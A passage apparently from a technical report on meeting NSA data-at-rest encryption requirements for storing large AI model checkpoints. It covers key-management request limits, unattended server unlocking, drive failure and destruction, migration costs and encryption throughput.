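These limits are less restrictive than they look, because moving the data also takes time. With 1 GB objects and one request for each, storage as fast as Meta's system for Llama 3, at 2 TB per second, would generate 2,000 requests per second, a fifth of the lowest standard limit. At that speed, the 1,000 hosts would need almost two hours to receive their 14 PB of data. Only the custom key store would slow them down, and not by much.

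At the same speed, smaller objects of 10 MB would generate 200,000 requests per second, twice the highest default. Reading a large object in slices could have a similar effect if S3 makes a key request for each slice. An owner who uses DSSE-KMS should therefore store checkpoints as large objects and read each one in a few large requests.

Caching keys reduces the count much further. For single-layer encryption, S3 Bucket Keys can reuse a temporary key across many objects, but AWS does not support this feature with DSSE-KMS. Programs that encrypt data before upload can also cache data keys, for example with the AWS Encryption SDK. The table assumes that 2,048 training servers write the checkpoint, as in a run with 16,384 GPUs, and that each reading host requests each distinct key once.

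| Method | Requests for one save | Requests for 1,000 full reads | Time for the reads at 10,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new key for every object | 14,000 | 14,000,000 | 23 minutes |
| One key per writing server | 2,048 | 2,048,000 | 3.4 minutes |
| One key for the whole checkpoint | 2,048 | 1,000 | 0.1 seconds |

With one key for the whole checkpoint, one server generates the key and the other 2,047 call KMS to decrypt a copy of it. Anyone who steals this key and the objects can read everything, whereas a stolen key for one object exposes only 1 GB. Separate keys make little difference on a host that loads the full checkpoint, because it needs every key anyway. Caching makes it harder to withdraw access, since a host can keep using a cached key after KMS stops answering its requests.

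An owner also can't reuse a GCM key indefinitely. AWS cites a limit of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, encryptions per key when the software chooses its starting values at random, and applies a stricter limit in its own systems. One checkpoint of 14,000 objects is far below the limit. But if the software encrypted each object in blocks of 1 MB under one key, a cluster saving every five minutes would reach the limit in a little over a day. It would also be difficult to count encryptions across thousands of servers sharing a key. Using a new key for each checkpoint avoids both problems and adds very few requests.

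An owner who prefers to keep DSSE-KMS can instead have one group of hosts download each object once and pass the data to the others over the cluster's own network. S3 then decrypts 14,000 objects instead of 14 million, but the network that carries the plaintext needs its own protection.

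## Authentication when no person is at the keyboard

Whenever a storage server loses power, both layers of encryption lock, and each stays locked until it receives a valid credential. On a laptop, the owner types a password or plugs in a token. A data centre may have hundreds of servers to unlock at once with nobody in the room, so another machine often has to supply the credentials.

### What NSA accepts as a credential

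For each layer, NSA accepts any of the following:

- a randomly generated password or passphrase;
- a randomly generated key on a USB token;
- a certificate on a smartcard or in what the package calls a "software capability".

A certificate is a signed file that links a public key to the name of a person or machine. The holder proves it has the matching private key by signing or decrypting something on request. A smartcard keeps the private key inside its chip. A software capability presumably does the same job without a card, which matters for servers because they rarely have card readers.

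Each layer must have its own credential, so someone who learns one password cannot open both layers with it. Under requirements DAR-CR-12 and DAR-CR-13, the two layers must also use different types of factor in a high-threat setting, such as a password for one and a smartcard for the other, but this is optional in a routine setting. An owner should find out which setting applies before choosing products, because Common Criteria does not require a file-encryption product to support more than one type of factor. Two products that accept only passwords would not meet the high-threat requirement.

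For a server, it matters more that the credentials for the two layers come from different places than that they are different types of factor. Different types help a person because a thief who finds a token in a bag still doesn't know the password. But a server keeps every credential as stored data. If its startup script reads a password from one file and a private key from another on the same boot drive, a thief who takes that drive gets both.

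A credential that is unique to its layer may still be the same on every server. If 500 servers share one outer password and one inner password, anyone who learns both can unlock every server. Giving each server its own pair requires 1,000 passwords, too many to memorise, so the owner has to store them. Keeping them all in a single list would allow one failure to compromise both layers. The owner can avoid this by keeping a separate list for each layer, each held by a different team.

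### The 102-bit minimum for passwords

NSA requires passwords to have a strength of at least 102 bits. Each bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a thief faces at least 2¹⁰², or about 5 × 10³⁰, equally likely passwords. For a password of L characters, each chosen at random from a set of N, the strength is L × log₂(N). Sixteen characters from a set of 83 give

16 × log₂(83) ≈ 16 × 6.375 ≈ 102 bits.

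A set of 83 characters is the smallest that reaches the minimum with a 16-character password. An owner who wants something easier to type can use a longer password from a smaller set, or a passphrase of random words.

| Each element chosen at random from | Bits per element | Elements needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 3.32 | 31 |
| 36 lower-case letters and digits | 5.17 | 20 |
| 83 letters, digits and symbols | 6.375 | 16 |
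| A list of 7,776 words | 12.92 | 8 |

This calculation holds only if a machine makes every choice at random. People tend to use words, names and dates, so a 16-character password that someone made up can be far easier to guess.

At a billion billion guesses a second, the rate used earlier for a 256-bit key, a thief would need about 80,000 years to try half of the possible 102-bit passwords. An eight-character password from the same set of characters has 51 bits, and he would find it in about a thousandth of a second. Common Criteria requires file-encryption products to condition a password, which means processing it into a value at least as long as the key it protects. Even if that value has 256 bits, only 2¹⁰² passwords could have produced it, so the thief would guess passwords instead, and the layer is only as strong as the password.

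A second layer with an equally strong password only doubles the work, to at most 2¹⁰² + 2¹⁰² = 2¹⁰³ guesses, because the thief can usually tell when the outer layer has opened and then start on the inner one. The one extra bit of strength hardly matters, since NSA adds the second layer to guard against flaws in the first.

The Full Disk Encryption international Technical Community treats repeated password guessing through a computer's own software as a threat. A product can resist this by limiting the number of attempts, but the limit doesn't help once a thief has extracted the protected key and can test passwords on their own machines. A strong password protects the data against both attacks.

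### Whether multifactor authentication is required

Multifactor authentication, in which one login demands two kinds of evidence, is stricter than giving each layer a single factor of a different type.

Version 5.1.0 is inconsistent about multifactor authentication. Section 5.5, which covers network storage, describes it as required, while DAR-CR-14 lists it as optional. NSA's reviewers check a design against the individual requirements, so an owner who relied on DAR-CR-14 would have a reasonable case. However, section 5.5 deals specifically with the equipment that holds checkpoints, so a reviewer could decide that it takes priority.

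The owner should ask NSA for a written answer before buying anything. Planning for the stricter reading would be prudent because NSA has made optional authentication rules mandatory before and a storage array is slow to replace.

Meeting the stricter reading is harder when nobody is at the server. An operator in another building could present a smartcard and a password to a control station, which would send one credential to the server. The server would receive only one factor even though the operator used two, so the owner also needs to ask NSA where the authentication has to take place. A fully automatic system has no close equivalent to this arrangement. It could store two secrets for each layer, but anyone who can copy one can probably copy the other if both are on the same machine.

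### Unattended operations and enterprise management

The package has several use cases, each with its own additional rules. Two of them come close to describing a checkpoint store.

NSA names data centres as an example of unattended operations, in which a remote control station unlocks the device. Anti-tamper measures matter more in this use case because nobody is beside the device to notice interference.

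In enterprise management, a central server manages many devices and can help unlock them. According to Common Criteria, a management server for file encryption may store part of the key chain, the series of keys that leads from the credential to the data. A thief who takes only the storage server then lacks part of the chain needed to decrypt the data. The use case for these products includes a trusted channel that protects communications between the two machines. The management server may also be able to issue a recovery credential or order a device to destroy its keys.

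A solution can normally cover only one use case. The only exception is that an owner may combine enterprise management with lost-and-found, which covers devices that go missing and are later recovered. An owner therefore cannot combine unattended operations with enterprise management, although most large clusters are centrally managed and unattended for much of the day.

The owner of such a site has to decide which description fits how its storage is unlocked. If technicians and guards are on site day and night, the servers are arguably attended, and enterprise management is the natural choice. If the building is usually empty, unattended operations fits better. Enterprise management lets a central server supply the keys, but the owner can't assume that unattended operations does too. Central software that only installs updates or monitors temperatures probably does not turn an unattended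 solution into a managed one, although the owner should confirm this with NSA.

Another option is to split the site into two solutions. For example, the storage used for training could come under the enterprise management use case, and an archive in an empty building could come under unattended operations. The owner would then need two registrations, two annual audits and a clear boundary between the systems. Combining both use cases in one solution would require a new deviation every year.

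### How a server unlocks itself over a network

In the simplest form of automatic unlocking, a storage server starts its operating system, connects to a key server and identifies itself with a certificate. The key server checks the certificate and returns the credential for one layer. A second key server does the same for the other layer, and the drives and files then unlock.

Each key server in this design holds a credential for every machine, which makes it an attractive target. Tang, an open-source program for unlocking Linux disks, stores no such credentials. It relies on elliptic-curve arithmetic, in which multiplying a point on a curve by a secret number is easy but working out the number from the result is infeasible. In the exchange below, G is a fixed public point.

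1. The key server chooses a secret number s and publishes S = sG.
2. When an administrator sets up a disk, the storage server chooses a random number c and calculates K = cS, which it uses to protect the disk key. It stores C = cG and deletes c and K.
3. After a restart, the storage server chooses a new random number e and sends X = C + eG to the key server.
4. The key server multiplies this by its secret and returns sX.
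5. The storage server subtracts eS. Since sX − eS = sC + seG − esG = sC, and sC = scG = cS, it has recovered K.

The random number e hides C from the key server, which never receives K either. A thief who takes the storage server has C but can't calculate K without s. However, Tang does not check which machine is making the request, so anyone who has C and can reach the key server can recover K. The protection therefore depends on keeping strangers off the key server's network.

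It is unclear whether Tang's method could count as a credential under the package, because it is not a password, a key on a USB token or a certificate. An owner who wants automatic unlocking in an approved layer could justify a certificate more easily.

### Restarting 500 servers after a power cut

Suppose a power cut stops all 500 storage servers in a cluster, and each needs two credentials to unlock. The file system spreads checkpoints across the servers, so training can't resume properly until nearly all of them are unlocked. The times below are assumptions for comparison and exclude the roughly ten minutes each server takes to start.

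Technicians entering the passwords by hand would have to look up and type 1,000 of them. At 90 seconds each, including the walk to the next server, the work takes 25 hours for one person or five hours for a team of five. A cluster with 16,384 accelerators would lose about 82,000 accelerator-hours during those five hours. Typing mistakes would add to the delay. If a technician gets one character in 200 wrong, about 77 of the 1,000 passwords will fail at the first attempt.

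With a remote station, an operator can select a server, check that it should be restarting and release a stored credential. At 30 seconds per credential, four operators would need a little over two hours. Approving a rack of 20 servers at a time would reduce the job to 50 approvals, which one person could finish in 25 minutes, but the operator would be less likely to notice a server in the wrong place.

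Automatic unlocking removes nearly all of this work. If each key server handles 20 requests a second, it can answer all 500 storage servers in 25 seconds. But the power cut may also have stopped the key servers, and they can't safely unlock themselves with secrets stored on their own drives. If there are two key servers for each layer, in case one fails, and each of the four needs two passwords, a technician can enter all eight in 12 minutes.

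| Method | Credentials that people handle | Time to unlock everything |
|---|---|---|
| By hand, five technicians | 1,000 | 5 hours |
| Remote station, four operators, one server at a time | 1,000 | About 2 hours |
| Automatic unlocking, key servers also restarted | 8 | About 13 minutes |

Many servers also have a small built-in management computer that lets an administrator use the keyboard and screen remotely. Operators sometimes use it to enter disk passwords without going to the server, although a person must still type them. The management computer handles every keystroke, so anyone who has taken control of it can record the passwords for both layers. An owner who uses this method should treat the management computers as part of the system that protects the checkpoints.

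### What a thief gains in each case

The faster methods need more equipment, so what a thief gains depends on which machines he takes and where the rest are. The table assumes that the stolen servers have lost power, the data in their memory has decayed, and both encryption products work correctly.

| Method | Thief takes one storage server | Thief takes the whole room |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | Two closed layers | Two closed layers, unless the room also contains the tokens or password lists |
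| Remote station in another building | Two closed layers, unless he can persuade an operator to unlock it | The same, for every server |
| Automatic, both sets of key servers elsewhere | Two closed layers, unless he can still reach the key servers | The same, but he may also have the network equipment that connects to them |
| Automatic, one set in the room | Two closed layers | One closed layer, if he can use the key servers he has taken |
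| Automatic, both sets in the room | Two closed layers | No closed layers, if he can use both sets of key servers |

A thief can use a stolen key server if it starts without a password. If the key servers have two closed layers of their own, a thief who takes everything in the room still does not get the storage credentials. This protection requires the 12 minutes of typing after each power cut. Letting the key servers start without passwords would save that time, but the saving would not justify the risk to a room full of classified weights.

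The security of hand unlocking depends on the technicians' habits. The Full Disk Encryption international Technical Community assumes that users keep tokens separate from the device and use them for nothing else. After inserting 500 tokens during a power cut, staff may want to leave them in place for the next one. Anyone who stole a server would then also have the credential for one layer, or for both if the technicians had left both tokens in place.

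A server that authenticates automatically must store something that identifies it, usually a private key, and anyone who steals the server also takes the key. The Full Disk Encryption international Technical Community expects attackers to search for secrets in unencrypted parts of the drive, startup settings, flash chips and security chips. Storing the private key in a security chip makes it harder to copy, but a thief who has the whole server may be able to use the key without copying it. The thief could reconnect the server somewhere inside the organisation's network and receive both credentials.

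The key servers should therefore accept requests only from the storage network. They also have to refuse a stolen machine, which they can do only if somebody notices that it is missing. During normal operation, monitoring software would probably report a missing server within minutes. A theft during a power cut is harder to notice, because all 500 servers disappear from the monitor together. Staff should account for every server before they turn automatic unlocking back on.

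### Whether a machine certificate can stand in for a user

The argument for machine certificates rests on the credential's purpose, which is to ensure that someone who steals a switched-off device lacks something needed to read it. A certificate can do this as well as a password if the key server is elsewhere and rejects the thief's requests. NSA accepts certificates held in software and has a use case for unattended systems, so it does not expect a person to be present at every server.

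The product standards also do not always tie a credential to one individual. Common Criteria allows an authorization factor to belong to "a community of users". Machines in a cluster are not ordinary users, but this rule shows that a file-encryption product can protect data without identifying the person who opened it. A technician who copies 1,000 passwords from a list adds little to security as an individual anyway. Certificates remove the need for that list, and the key server can record each request and revoke one machine's access without affecting the others.

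Critics can reply that a person also judges whether a device should be unlocked. A technician can notice an unfamiliar cable attached to a server, and an operator can ask why it restarted at three in the morning. With automatic unlocking, a server needs only power and a network connection to unlock. It is then on but unauthenticated, a state the package counts as protected, for only a few seconds at each start.

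Parts of the product standards depend on a person being present. The Full Disk Encryption international Technical Community describes the component that collects credentials as interacting with a user. When separate products collect the credential and encrypt the drive, the Community assumes that the two products are physically close and that a user would notice anyone interfering with the connection. Neither assumption is safe when the credential comes from another building.

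Full-disk encryption may leave a small part of the drive unencrypted to hold the software that starts the computer and requests a credential. An attacker could alter this software and return the drive. Neither the package nor the product tests cover this threat. A person might also type a password into the altered program, but an automatic system would supply its credential every time. A key server can reduce the risk by requesting measurements of the startup software from the storage server's security chip and responding only if they have not changed. After a legitimate update, the key server would also not respond unless administrators had registered the new measurements first.

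The argument for certificates is convincing for theft, because a certificate and a remote key server can keep a thief who has only the storage server from reading the data, which is the main purpose of the rule. But it is weak for tampering, because no one is present who might question an unexpected restart.

An owner can keep some of that judgement by automating only one layer. In the 500-server example, key servers could open the outer layer while four operators released the inner layer's credentials from a remote station. At 30 seconds per server, the operators would need just over an hour. A thief who took everything in the room and the outer layer's key servers would still have to get through the inner layer, as would one who reconnected a stolen server to the network.

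The owner would also need operators on duty at all hours. If each server restarts once a month, the operators would receive about 17 requests on an ordinary day, few enough to check each one against the maintenance schedule. NSA would still have to accept the arrangement under a single use case, which could be difficult because one layer would follow the enterprise management pattern and the other the unattended operations pattern.

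## Physical control, failed drives and data already stored

Encryption stops a thief from reading a drive, but it does not reveal whether someone altered the drive and put it back. NSA therefore requires owners to keep devices under continuous physical control. This essentially means that nobody outside the approved group should be able to handle a device unnoticed, but the Authorizing Official sets the exact definition for each solution.

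The cryptsetup flaw fixed in 2022 shows why physical control has to be continuous. An attacker needed access to the disk twice to exploit it, so an owner who had kept strangers away from the disk would have been safe even without knowing about the flaw.

### From hotel rooms to data halls

The package's examples of physical control deal with travellers' concerns, such as hotel rooms, luggage and stickers. A storage server is easier to control in most respects because it stays behind locked doors, with guards and cameras. However, no single person looks after it, and technicians, electricians, cooling contractors and cleaners all have reasons to enter the room. Unlike a traveller, who usually knows whether he left his laptop in the hotel, the operator of a data hall has to work out from entry records and camera footage whether anyone was alone with a rack.

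The Authorizing Official's definition should cover the lapses that happen in such a room, such as a camera that fails for an hour or a box of old drives left in a corridor. One workable definition would treat equipment as controlled while it is in a locked room with working entry records or held by two named staff members. All other equipment would count as lost until someone had accounted for it. A rented cage in a commercial data centre would fit this definition less easily, because the landlord's staff may have keys.

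Under requirement DAR-EU-39, unattended systems must have anti-tamper protection or a way to detect tampering. A common choice is a switch that reports when someone opens a server's case, but drives in most storage servers slide out of the front, so a thief can remove one without opening the case. The storage software will detect a missing drive within seconds, but it may also start using the drive again automatically when it is returned. The owner should turn that feature off so that a drive that goes missing, even for a few minutes, stays out of use until someone finds out why.

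Detection also has to work during a power cut, when the storage software is not running, and numbered seals need no power. Sealing every slot in a cluster of 10,000 drives would be impractical, but if the cluster has 500 servers with 20 to a rack, 50 seals are enough for the front and back doors of all 25 racks.

### Drive, server or cluster

NSA's rules on lost equipment apply to a "device", which in a cluster could mean a drive, a server or the whole system. Under requirement DAR-EU-2, an owner who recovers a lost device must destroy its storage. If a drive goes missing from one of the 500 servers and later turns up in a storeroom, what the owner must destroy depends on which of these counts as the device.

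| Unit treated as the device | Units to account for | What the owner lost | What the owner has to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | 10,000 | A whole device | One drive |
| Server | 500 | Part of a device | One drive, or all 20 on a strict reading |
| Whole cluster | 1 | Part of a device | One drive, or all 10,000 on a strict reading |

Treating the cluster as the device gives poor results whether the requirements are read strictly or leniently. Under a strict reading, the owner could lose every checkpoint because of a misplaced drive. Under a lenient one, the owner could say that the device never left the room, so there was nothing to report.

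Treating the drive as the device gives the most sensible result for losses but doesn't match where the encryption runs. In the HS pairing, the inner layer runs on the server, so the server is the smallest unit that contains both layers. Treating the server as the device also fits the version 5.0 limit of one device per solution. In a design that encrypts files on the training servers, the smallest unit that contains both layers is the cluster.

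An owner with an HS design could reasonably register each server as a device and track each drive as part of it. The Authorizing Official would need to agree in writing that losing one drive leads to a report, an inspection of its server and the destruction of that drive alone. The server needs inspecting because whoever took the drive also had access to the machine.

Tracking drives individually takes more work than tracking servers. If staff record each item correctly 99.9 percent of the time, a count of 10,000 drives produces about ten errors to resolve, while a count of 500 servers usually produces none. Software can read the serial numbers of installed drives, so staff can focus the physical count on spares and drives awaiting destruction. Inspecting 500 servers at ten minutes each takes about 83 hours, and staff can do it without removing any drives.

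Staff who find a lost drive should not connect it to a server to see what is on it, because someone may have changed its firmware to attack any computer it is plugged into. Staff can identify the drive from the serial number on its label and send it for destruction.

A thief might also take a whole server. An owner who recovers it must discard all 20 drives, which at 20 TB each is 400 TB of raw storage. In the earlier example, the file system stores data across groups of ten drives and can rebuild it if two drives in a group fail. If each drive in a group is in a different server, the checkpoints survive the loss of one server because each group loses at most one drive.

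The package has a separate lost-and-found use case for equipment outside continuous physical control. In version 5.0, NSA offered it for the HS, HF, HH and PF pairings but not for SF, so a server with ordinary drives and two layers of software encryption did not qualify. NSA refers to a "device or system" in its description, which gives some support to owners who want to treat more than one machine as a unit.

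### How many drives fail in a year

The cloud storage company Backblaze (2026) reported an annual failure rate of 1.24 percent across more than 341,000 of its hard drives in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 drives would lose about 124 a year, or two to three a week. Among drives of 20 TB or more, the rate was 0.85 percent, which would mean 85 failures a year in a cluster of the same size. Those drives are probably newer than the rest, so their rate may rise with age.

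The overall failure rate changes a little from year to year. Backblaze (2026) reported 1.36 percent for 2025, which would mean 136 failures in a cluster of this size. The first-quarter figures for 2026 call for caution, because Backblaze (2026) found something unusual in the data that was not entirely a failure trend and rechecked its assumptions before publishing. An estimate of 85 to 140 failures a year is reasonable for hard drives but does not apply to flash.

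The annual failure rate for a single model can be much higher. The technology news site Tom's Hardware reports in *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report* that one of Backblaze's Toshiba models had a rate of 16.95 percent in one quarter and 4.14 percent in the next, after a firmware update. The rate for an HGST model about 7.5 years old reached double digits, possibly because of vibration. An order of 10,000 drives may consist of a single model, and at 16.95 percent a year the owner would lose about 1,700 of them. If the drives are self-encrypting, their security certificate might not cover updated firmware, and the owner would then have to choose between frequent failures and uncertified firmware.

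### Returning, erasing or destroying failed drives

Most businesses return failed drives under warranty. The two encryption layers should still protect a returned drive, but the company receiving it may have made one of those layers. A drive maker holds the keys that sign its firmware and often has diagnostic tools that outsiders lack, so the owner then relies mainly on the inner layer. Manufacturers also refurbish returned drives and ship them to other customers.

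Cryptographic erase makes data unreadable by destroying the key that encrypts it. It takes seconds and leaves the drive intact, but it works only if the drive responds to commands and destroys every copy of the key. The 840 EVO drives that Meijer and van Gastel studied sometimes kept an old, unprotected copy of the key.

Many failed drives can still respond to commands. Backblaze (2025) asked whether a drive fails when it stops working or when its operator decides it has failed. An operator who withdraws a drive because of warning signs can usually erase it first. If half of the 124 failures were of this kind, only the other 62 drives would be unable to confirm an erase.

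| Method | Drives it can handle | What the owner still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Return under warranty | All 124 | Both encryption layers, one of which the recipient may have made |
| Cryptographic erase, then release | About 62 | The drive's report that it has destroyed its key |
| Destruction | All 124 | The staff and equipment that destroy the drives |

An owner who destroys failed drives can't return them for warranty replacements. At an assumed $500 a drive, replacing 124 drives a year costs $62,000. If an accelerator costs $2 an hour, running a cluster of 16,384 costs that much in just under two hours. For classified checkpoints, the saving from warranty returns is too small to justify the risk. Some storage vendors also sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives and still receive replacements.

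The best routine is to erase every drive that responds and then destroy all the drives. Erasing protects the data until the drive is shredded, and shredding destroys any data that a faulty erase left behind.

### When a dead drive cannot confirm an erase

If a drive does not respond to an erase command, staff should record the erase as failed and keep the drive under the same control as one in service. Overwriting is not an alternative, and the Alabama Office of Information Technology's *Standard 681S3 Media Sanitization* (2022), written for state agencies, excludes it for damaged media. Deleting the drive's credential from a key server isn't enough either, because the encrypted key remains on the drive, and on a badly designed drive that key may not depend on the credential.

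The owner can sometimes destroy the inner key instead, since that key is usually held outside the drive. But if the key covers a whole volume, destroying it would also make the data on the volume's other drives unreadable. Using a separate key for each model or checkpoint makes this option more useful, though only for data the owner no longer wants.

The remaining choices are physical. A degausser erases magnetic media with a strong magnetic field. According to the Alabama Office of Information Technology, it can work on damaged drives and leaves a modern hard drive permanently unusable. It has no effect on flash, which does not store data magnetically.

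NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2026) is the authority for classified drives. It has separate entries for ordinary hard drives, solid-state devices and heat-assisted magnetic recording. Heat-assisted drives, which include some of the largest now on sale, use a laser to warm each spot before writing because the magnetic material resists change at normal temperatures. This resistance may also make the drives harder to degauss, so an owner should identify the recording method before choosing a degausser. NSA issued this edition of the manual on 19 February 2026. Version 5.1.0 of the package came out five weeks later but cites the December 2020 edition.

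NSA's *Policy Manual 9-12* (2014), since superseded, described destroying hard drives by breaking them into particles about 2 mm across, and recommended doing so in bulk with other storage devices. At a trillion bits per square inch, roughly the density of current large drives, one side of a 2 mm square can still hold about 775 MB, or nearly 390 million weights at 2 bytes each. Reading it would require laboratory equipment and considerable luck, and the data would still be encrypted. Mixing the fragments of many drives makes the right ones even harder to find.

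### Moving an existing store under the package

NSA does not allow an owner to apply the solution to a device that already holds data, or to re-provision components from a non-CSfC solution. The rule excludes drives that may still hold old plaintext where the encryption software can't reach it, and components with an uncertain history from before the package's controls applied.

Under the package, an organisation can't reuse its old servers and drives in the new solution, even after erasing them. An organisation with 100 PB of checkpoints therefore needs a second store. Without this rule, it could empty, encrypt and refill a few servers at a time, using little extra hardware.

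If a fifth of the new store's space holds redundant data, 100 PB of checkpoints needs 125 PB of raw capacity, or 6,250 drives of 20 TB in 313 servers. The drives alone would cost about $3.1 million at the assumed $500 each. The price could be higher, since Tom's Hardware refers to a shortage of memory chips and storage that began in late 2025.

Much of that data may not be worth moving. If the store contains full checkpoints at 14 bytes per parameter and the owner keeps only the working weights, at 2 bytes per parameter, 100 PB shrinks to about 14.3 PB, and the new store needs about 893 drives. The copying times below exclude any slowdown from encryption.

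| Copying rate | All 100 PB | Working weights only, 14.3 PB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB per second | 116 days | 17 days |
| 100 GB per second | 12 days | 1.7 days |
| 2 TB per second | 14 hours | 2 hours |

The middle rate is a realistic target for a large site. It requires only about 320 MB per second from each of the 313 new servers, but the old store has to supply the data while serving other jobs. After the copy, the owner should read everything back and compare checksums before destroying the originals. Reading back the full store at the same rate takes another 12 days.

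A training run in progress would compete with the copying. A cluster that saves 14 TB every five minutes writes about 47 GB per second, almost half of the middle rate. The owner can avoid most of the conflict by sending new checkpoints to the new store from the first day and letting the recovery copies on the old store expire.

The old drives still contain the original data. If that data is classified, the drives must keep the protection they had before the move until the owner destroys them.

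The ban on reusing components also affects repairs. A technician can't fill an empty slot with a spare from an unclassified cluster, and a refurbished warranty replacement may have come from another owner's system. The owner of 10,000 drives should therefore keep a stock of new spares, perhaps enough to cover three months of failures. At Backblaze's overall failure rate, that is about 31 drives.

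A private company that copies the design voluntarily can decide to reuse its drives. The main risk is leftover plaintext, which matters less if the drives have encrypted their data from the start.

### Powering off and disabling sleep

NSA requires owners to power off idle devices and disable sleep, because keys stay in memory when a device is on but unused.

Administrators can easily meet the sleep rule on a storage server by turning sleep off. Letting a drive stop spinning to save electricity is separate from sleep. The drive's controller still has power, so a self-encrypting drive can remain unlocked. With sleep disabled, operators also can't lock a server remotely by putting it into a safe sleep state, so an operator who discovers an intruder would have to power the server off.

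The idle rule is harder to apply to a storage server, because nobody uses its keyboard and it would always count as idle by a laptop's standard. Requests from other machines are a better measure of activity, and a training run produces them at every save. The package includes an exception to the rule, which lets the storage for a live run stay on without a deviation.

| Equipment | Sleep disabled | Powered off when idle |
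|---|---|---|
| Storage for a live training run | Met | Excused by the exception |
| Archive that staff switch off between uses | Met | Met |
| Archive left on for convenience | Met | Deviation needed, unless the exception applies |
| Training servers with local checkpoints, left on between jobs | Met | Deviation needed, unless the exception applies |

An owner can avoid a deviation for the training servers by deleting local checkpoints and shutting the machines down when no job is waiting. For the archive, the burden of complying is the time needed to unlock it. The 893 drives of working weights would fill 45 servers with two credentials each, so one technician would need two and a quarter hours to type the 90 passwords at 90 seconds each. That is reasonable for an archive opened once a month, but researchers would soon object if they needed it every morning.

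## The time cost of encrypting a checkpoint twice

NSA sets no minimum speed for a solution, so one can comply with the package and still be too slow for training. Speed matters because large training runs are usually synchronous, as MLCommons, the industry group behind the MLPerf benchmarks, explains. Every machine works from the same weights, so one failure stops them all until they reload a checkpoint. *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI*, from the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, says that checkpointing delays can leave a lot of computing capacity idle.

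Encryption itself takes little time on current processors. The delay depends more on which machines encrypt the checkpoint, how the software moves the data and whether training has to pause.

### The processor time for one layer

Suppose a cluster has to write the 14 TB checkpoint in 60 seconds. The required rate is

14,000 GB ÷ 60 s ≈ 233 GB/s.

Dividing this by the speed at which one processor core encrypts gives the number of cores that one layer of software encryption needs.

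That speed depends on the mode, which is the method for applying AES to data longer than one 16-byte block. NSA accepts three modes: XTS, GCM and CBC. With XTS and GCM, a processor can work on many blocks at once. CBC mixes each block with the encrypted version of the previous one, so the processor has to finish one block before it starts the next.

Biggers (2025), in *fscrypt*, measured AES-256-XTS at 16,171 MB/s on an Intel Emerald Rapids server processor, encrypting 4,096 bytes at a time. *Add VAES and VPCLMULQDQ accelerated AES-GCM*, from Google's cryptographic library BoringSSL, reports 11,827 MB/s for GCM on the same type of processor with the same message size.

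The CBC figure is an estimate based on Intel's measurement of 2.64 processor cycles per byte for AES with a 128-bit key on an early Xeon Scalable processor. AES-256 repeats its main step 14 times instead of 10, which suggests about 3.7 cycles per byte, or 0.8 GB/s at 3 GHz. Newer processors are probably somewhat faster.

| Mode | Speed of one core | Cores needed in total | Cores on each of 1,000 training hosts | Cores on each of 50 storage servers |
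|---|---|---|---|---|
| XTS | 16.2 GB/s | 14.4 | 0.014 | 0.29 |
| GCM | 11.8 GB/s | 19.7 | 0.020 | 0.39 |
| CBC (estimate) | 0.8 GB/s | About 290 | 0.29 | 5.7 |

With XTS, each training host would spend less than one second of one core's time encrypting its 14 GB. Each storage server would encrypt 20 times as much data but still use less than a third of a core. Only CBC makes a noticeable difference, and an owner who can choose the mode should avoid it for a software layer.

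Better software does not close that gap. AMD's *Accelerating Applications with AOCL Cryptography* compares AMD's library with the widely used OpenSSL in a program for encrypted network connections. On a 128-core EPYC 9755, AMD's library was 72 percent faster for AES-256-GCM but only 23 percent faster for AES-256-CBC.

The age of the software matters for the other modes too. The XTS and GCM speeds in the table rely on vector instructions, which let a core encrypt several blocks in one step. BoringSSL's previous code, which did not use them, ran GCM at 4,831 MB/s on the same Emerald Rapids processor, so the cluster would need 48 cores instead of 20. *Faster AES-XTS on modern x86_64 CPUs* (Biggers, 2024) reports a similar difference for XTS on Intel's older Ice Lake processors, where the speed rose from 5,136 to as much as 10,215 MB/s. An owner who must keep an evaluated version of a product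 may be using the slower code, and can ask the vendor which instructions that version supports.

### The speeds that checkpoint storage reaches

A target of 60 seconds is realistic for good storage. MLCommons tests checkpointing in its MLPerf Storage benchmark, and StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* reports the latest results, from September 2026. The last column below converts each speed into the time for a 14 TB checkpoint.

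| System | Checkpoint write speed | Time to write 14 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Everpure FlashBlade//EXA, 30 data nodes | 877.5 GiB/s | 15 s |
| Azure Managed Lustre, 128 clients | 642.2 GiB/s | 20 s |
| TuringData F9200, three storage nodes | 307.1 GiB/s | 42 s |
| NVIDIA AIStore, an object store | 133.3 GiB/s | 98 s |

The vendors ran these tests themselves, and MLCommons audited the results. Everpure's fastest result came from a simulated model of 1.25 trillion parameters, whose checkpoint took 17.74 seconds to write. At the reported speed, the checkpoint was about 16.7 TB, or 13.4 bytes per parameter, close to the 14 bytes used in the example. TuringData's result is for a much smaller model of 70 billion parameters, so its system might perform differently with a 14 TB checkpoint.

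StorageReview does not say whether any of the systems had encryption on, so an owner can't treat these results as speeds for storage with two layers of encryption, or even one. For a system as fast as Everpure's, a software layer using XTS would need about 58 cores, or about two for each of the 30 data nodes.

The benchmark would also be a poor test of encryption on the training hosts. It replaces the model's computation with timed waits so that vendors can take part without buying accelerators (NVIDIA, 2026). The hosts' processors therefore have less to do than in a real training run, and more time for encryption.

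Some government supercomputers have much faster storage. *Beyond Throughput* (Zheng, 2025) lists 650 GB/s for the Lustre file system on Argonne National Laboratory's Polaris and 30 TB/s for DAOS, the storage system on Argonne's larger machine, Aurora. Encrypting 30 TB/s with XTS would take about 1,855 cores, or one for every 34 of Aurora's 63,744 GPUs. That is a modest load if the training hosts do the encryption, but a heavy one for a small group of storage servers.

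### Why each pairing costs differently

The pairings differ in where their two layers run. The table shows how many processor cores each pairing would need in the 60-second example if every software layer used XTS. It leaves out PF, which is for phones and tablets.

| Pairing | Cores on each of 50 storage servers | Cores on each of 1,000 training hosts |
|---|---|---|
| HH: two hardware layers | None | None |
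| HF: drive and client-side file encryption | None | 0.014 |
| HS: drive and server software | 0.29 | None |
| SF: server software and client-side file encryption | 0.29 | 0.014 |
| S2: two software layers on the storage servers | 0.58 | None |

Redundancy gives the servers more data to encrypt. If the file system uses a fifth of its space for redundancy, a 14 TB checkpoint takes up 17.5 TB on the drives, so software that encrypts after the redundancy is added has to process 25% more data.

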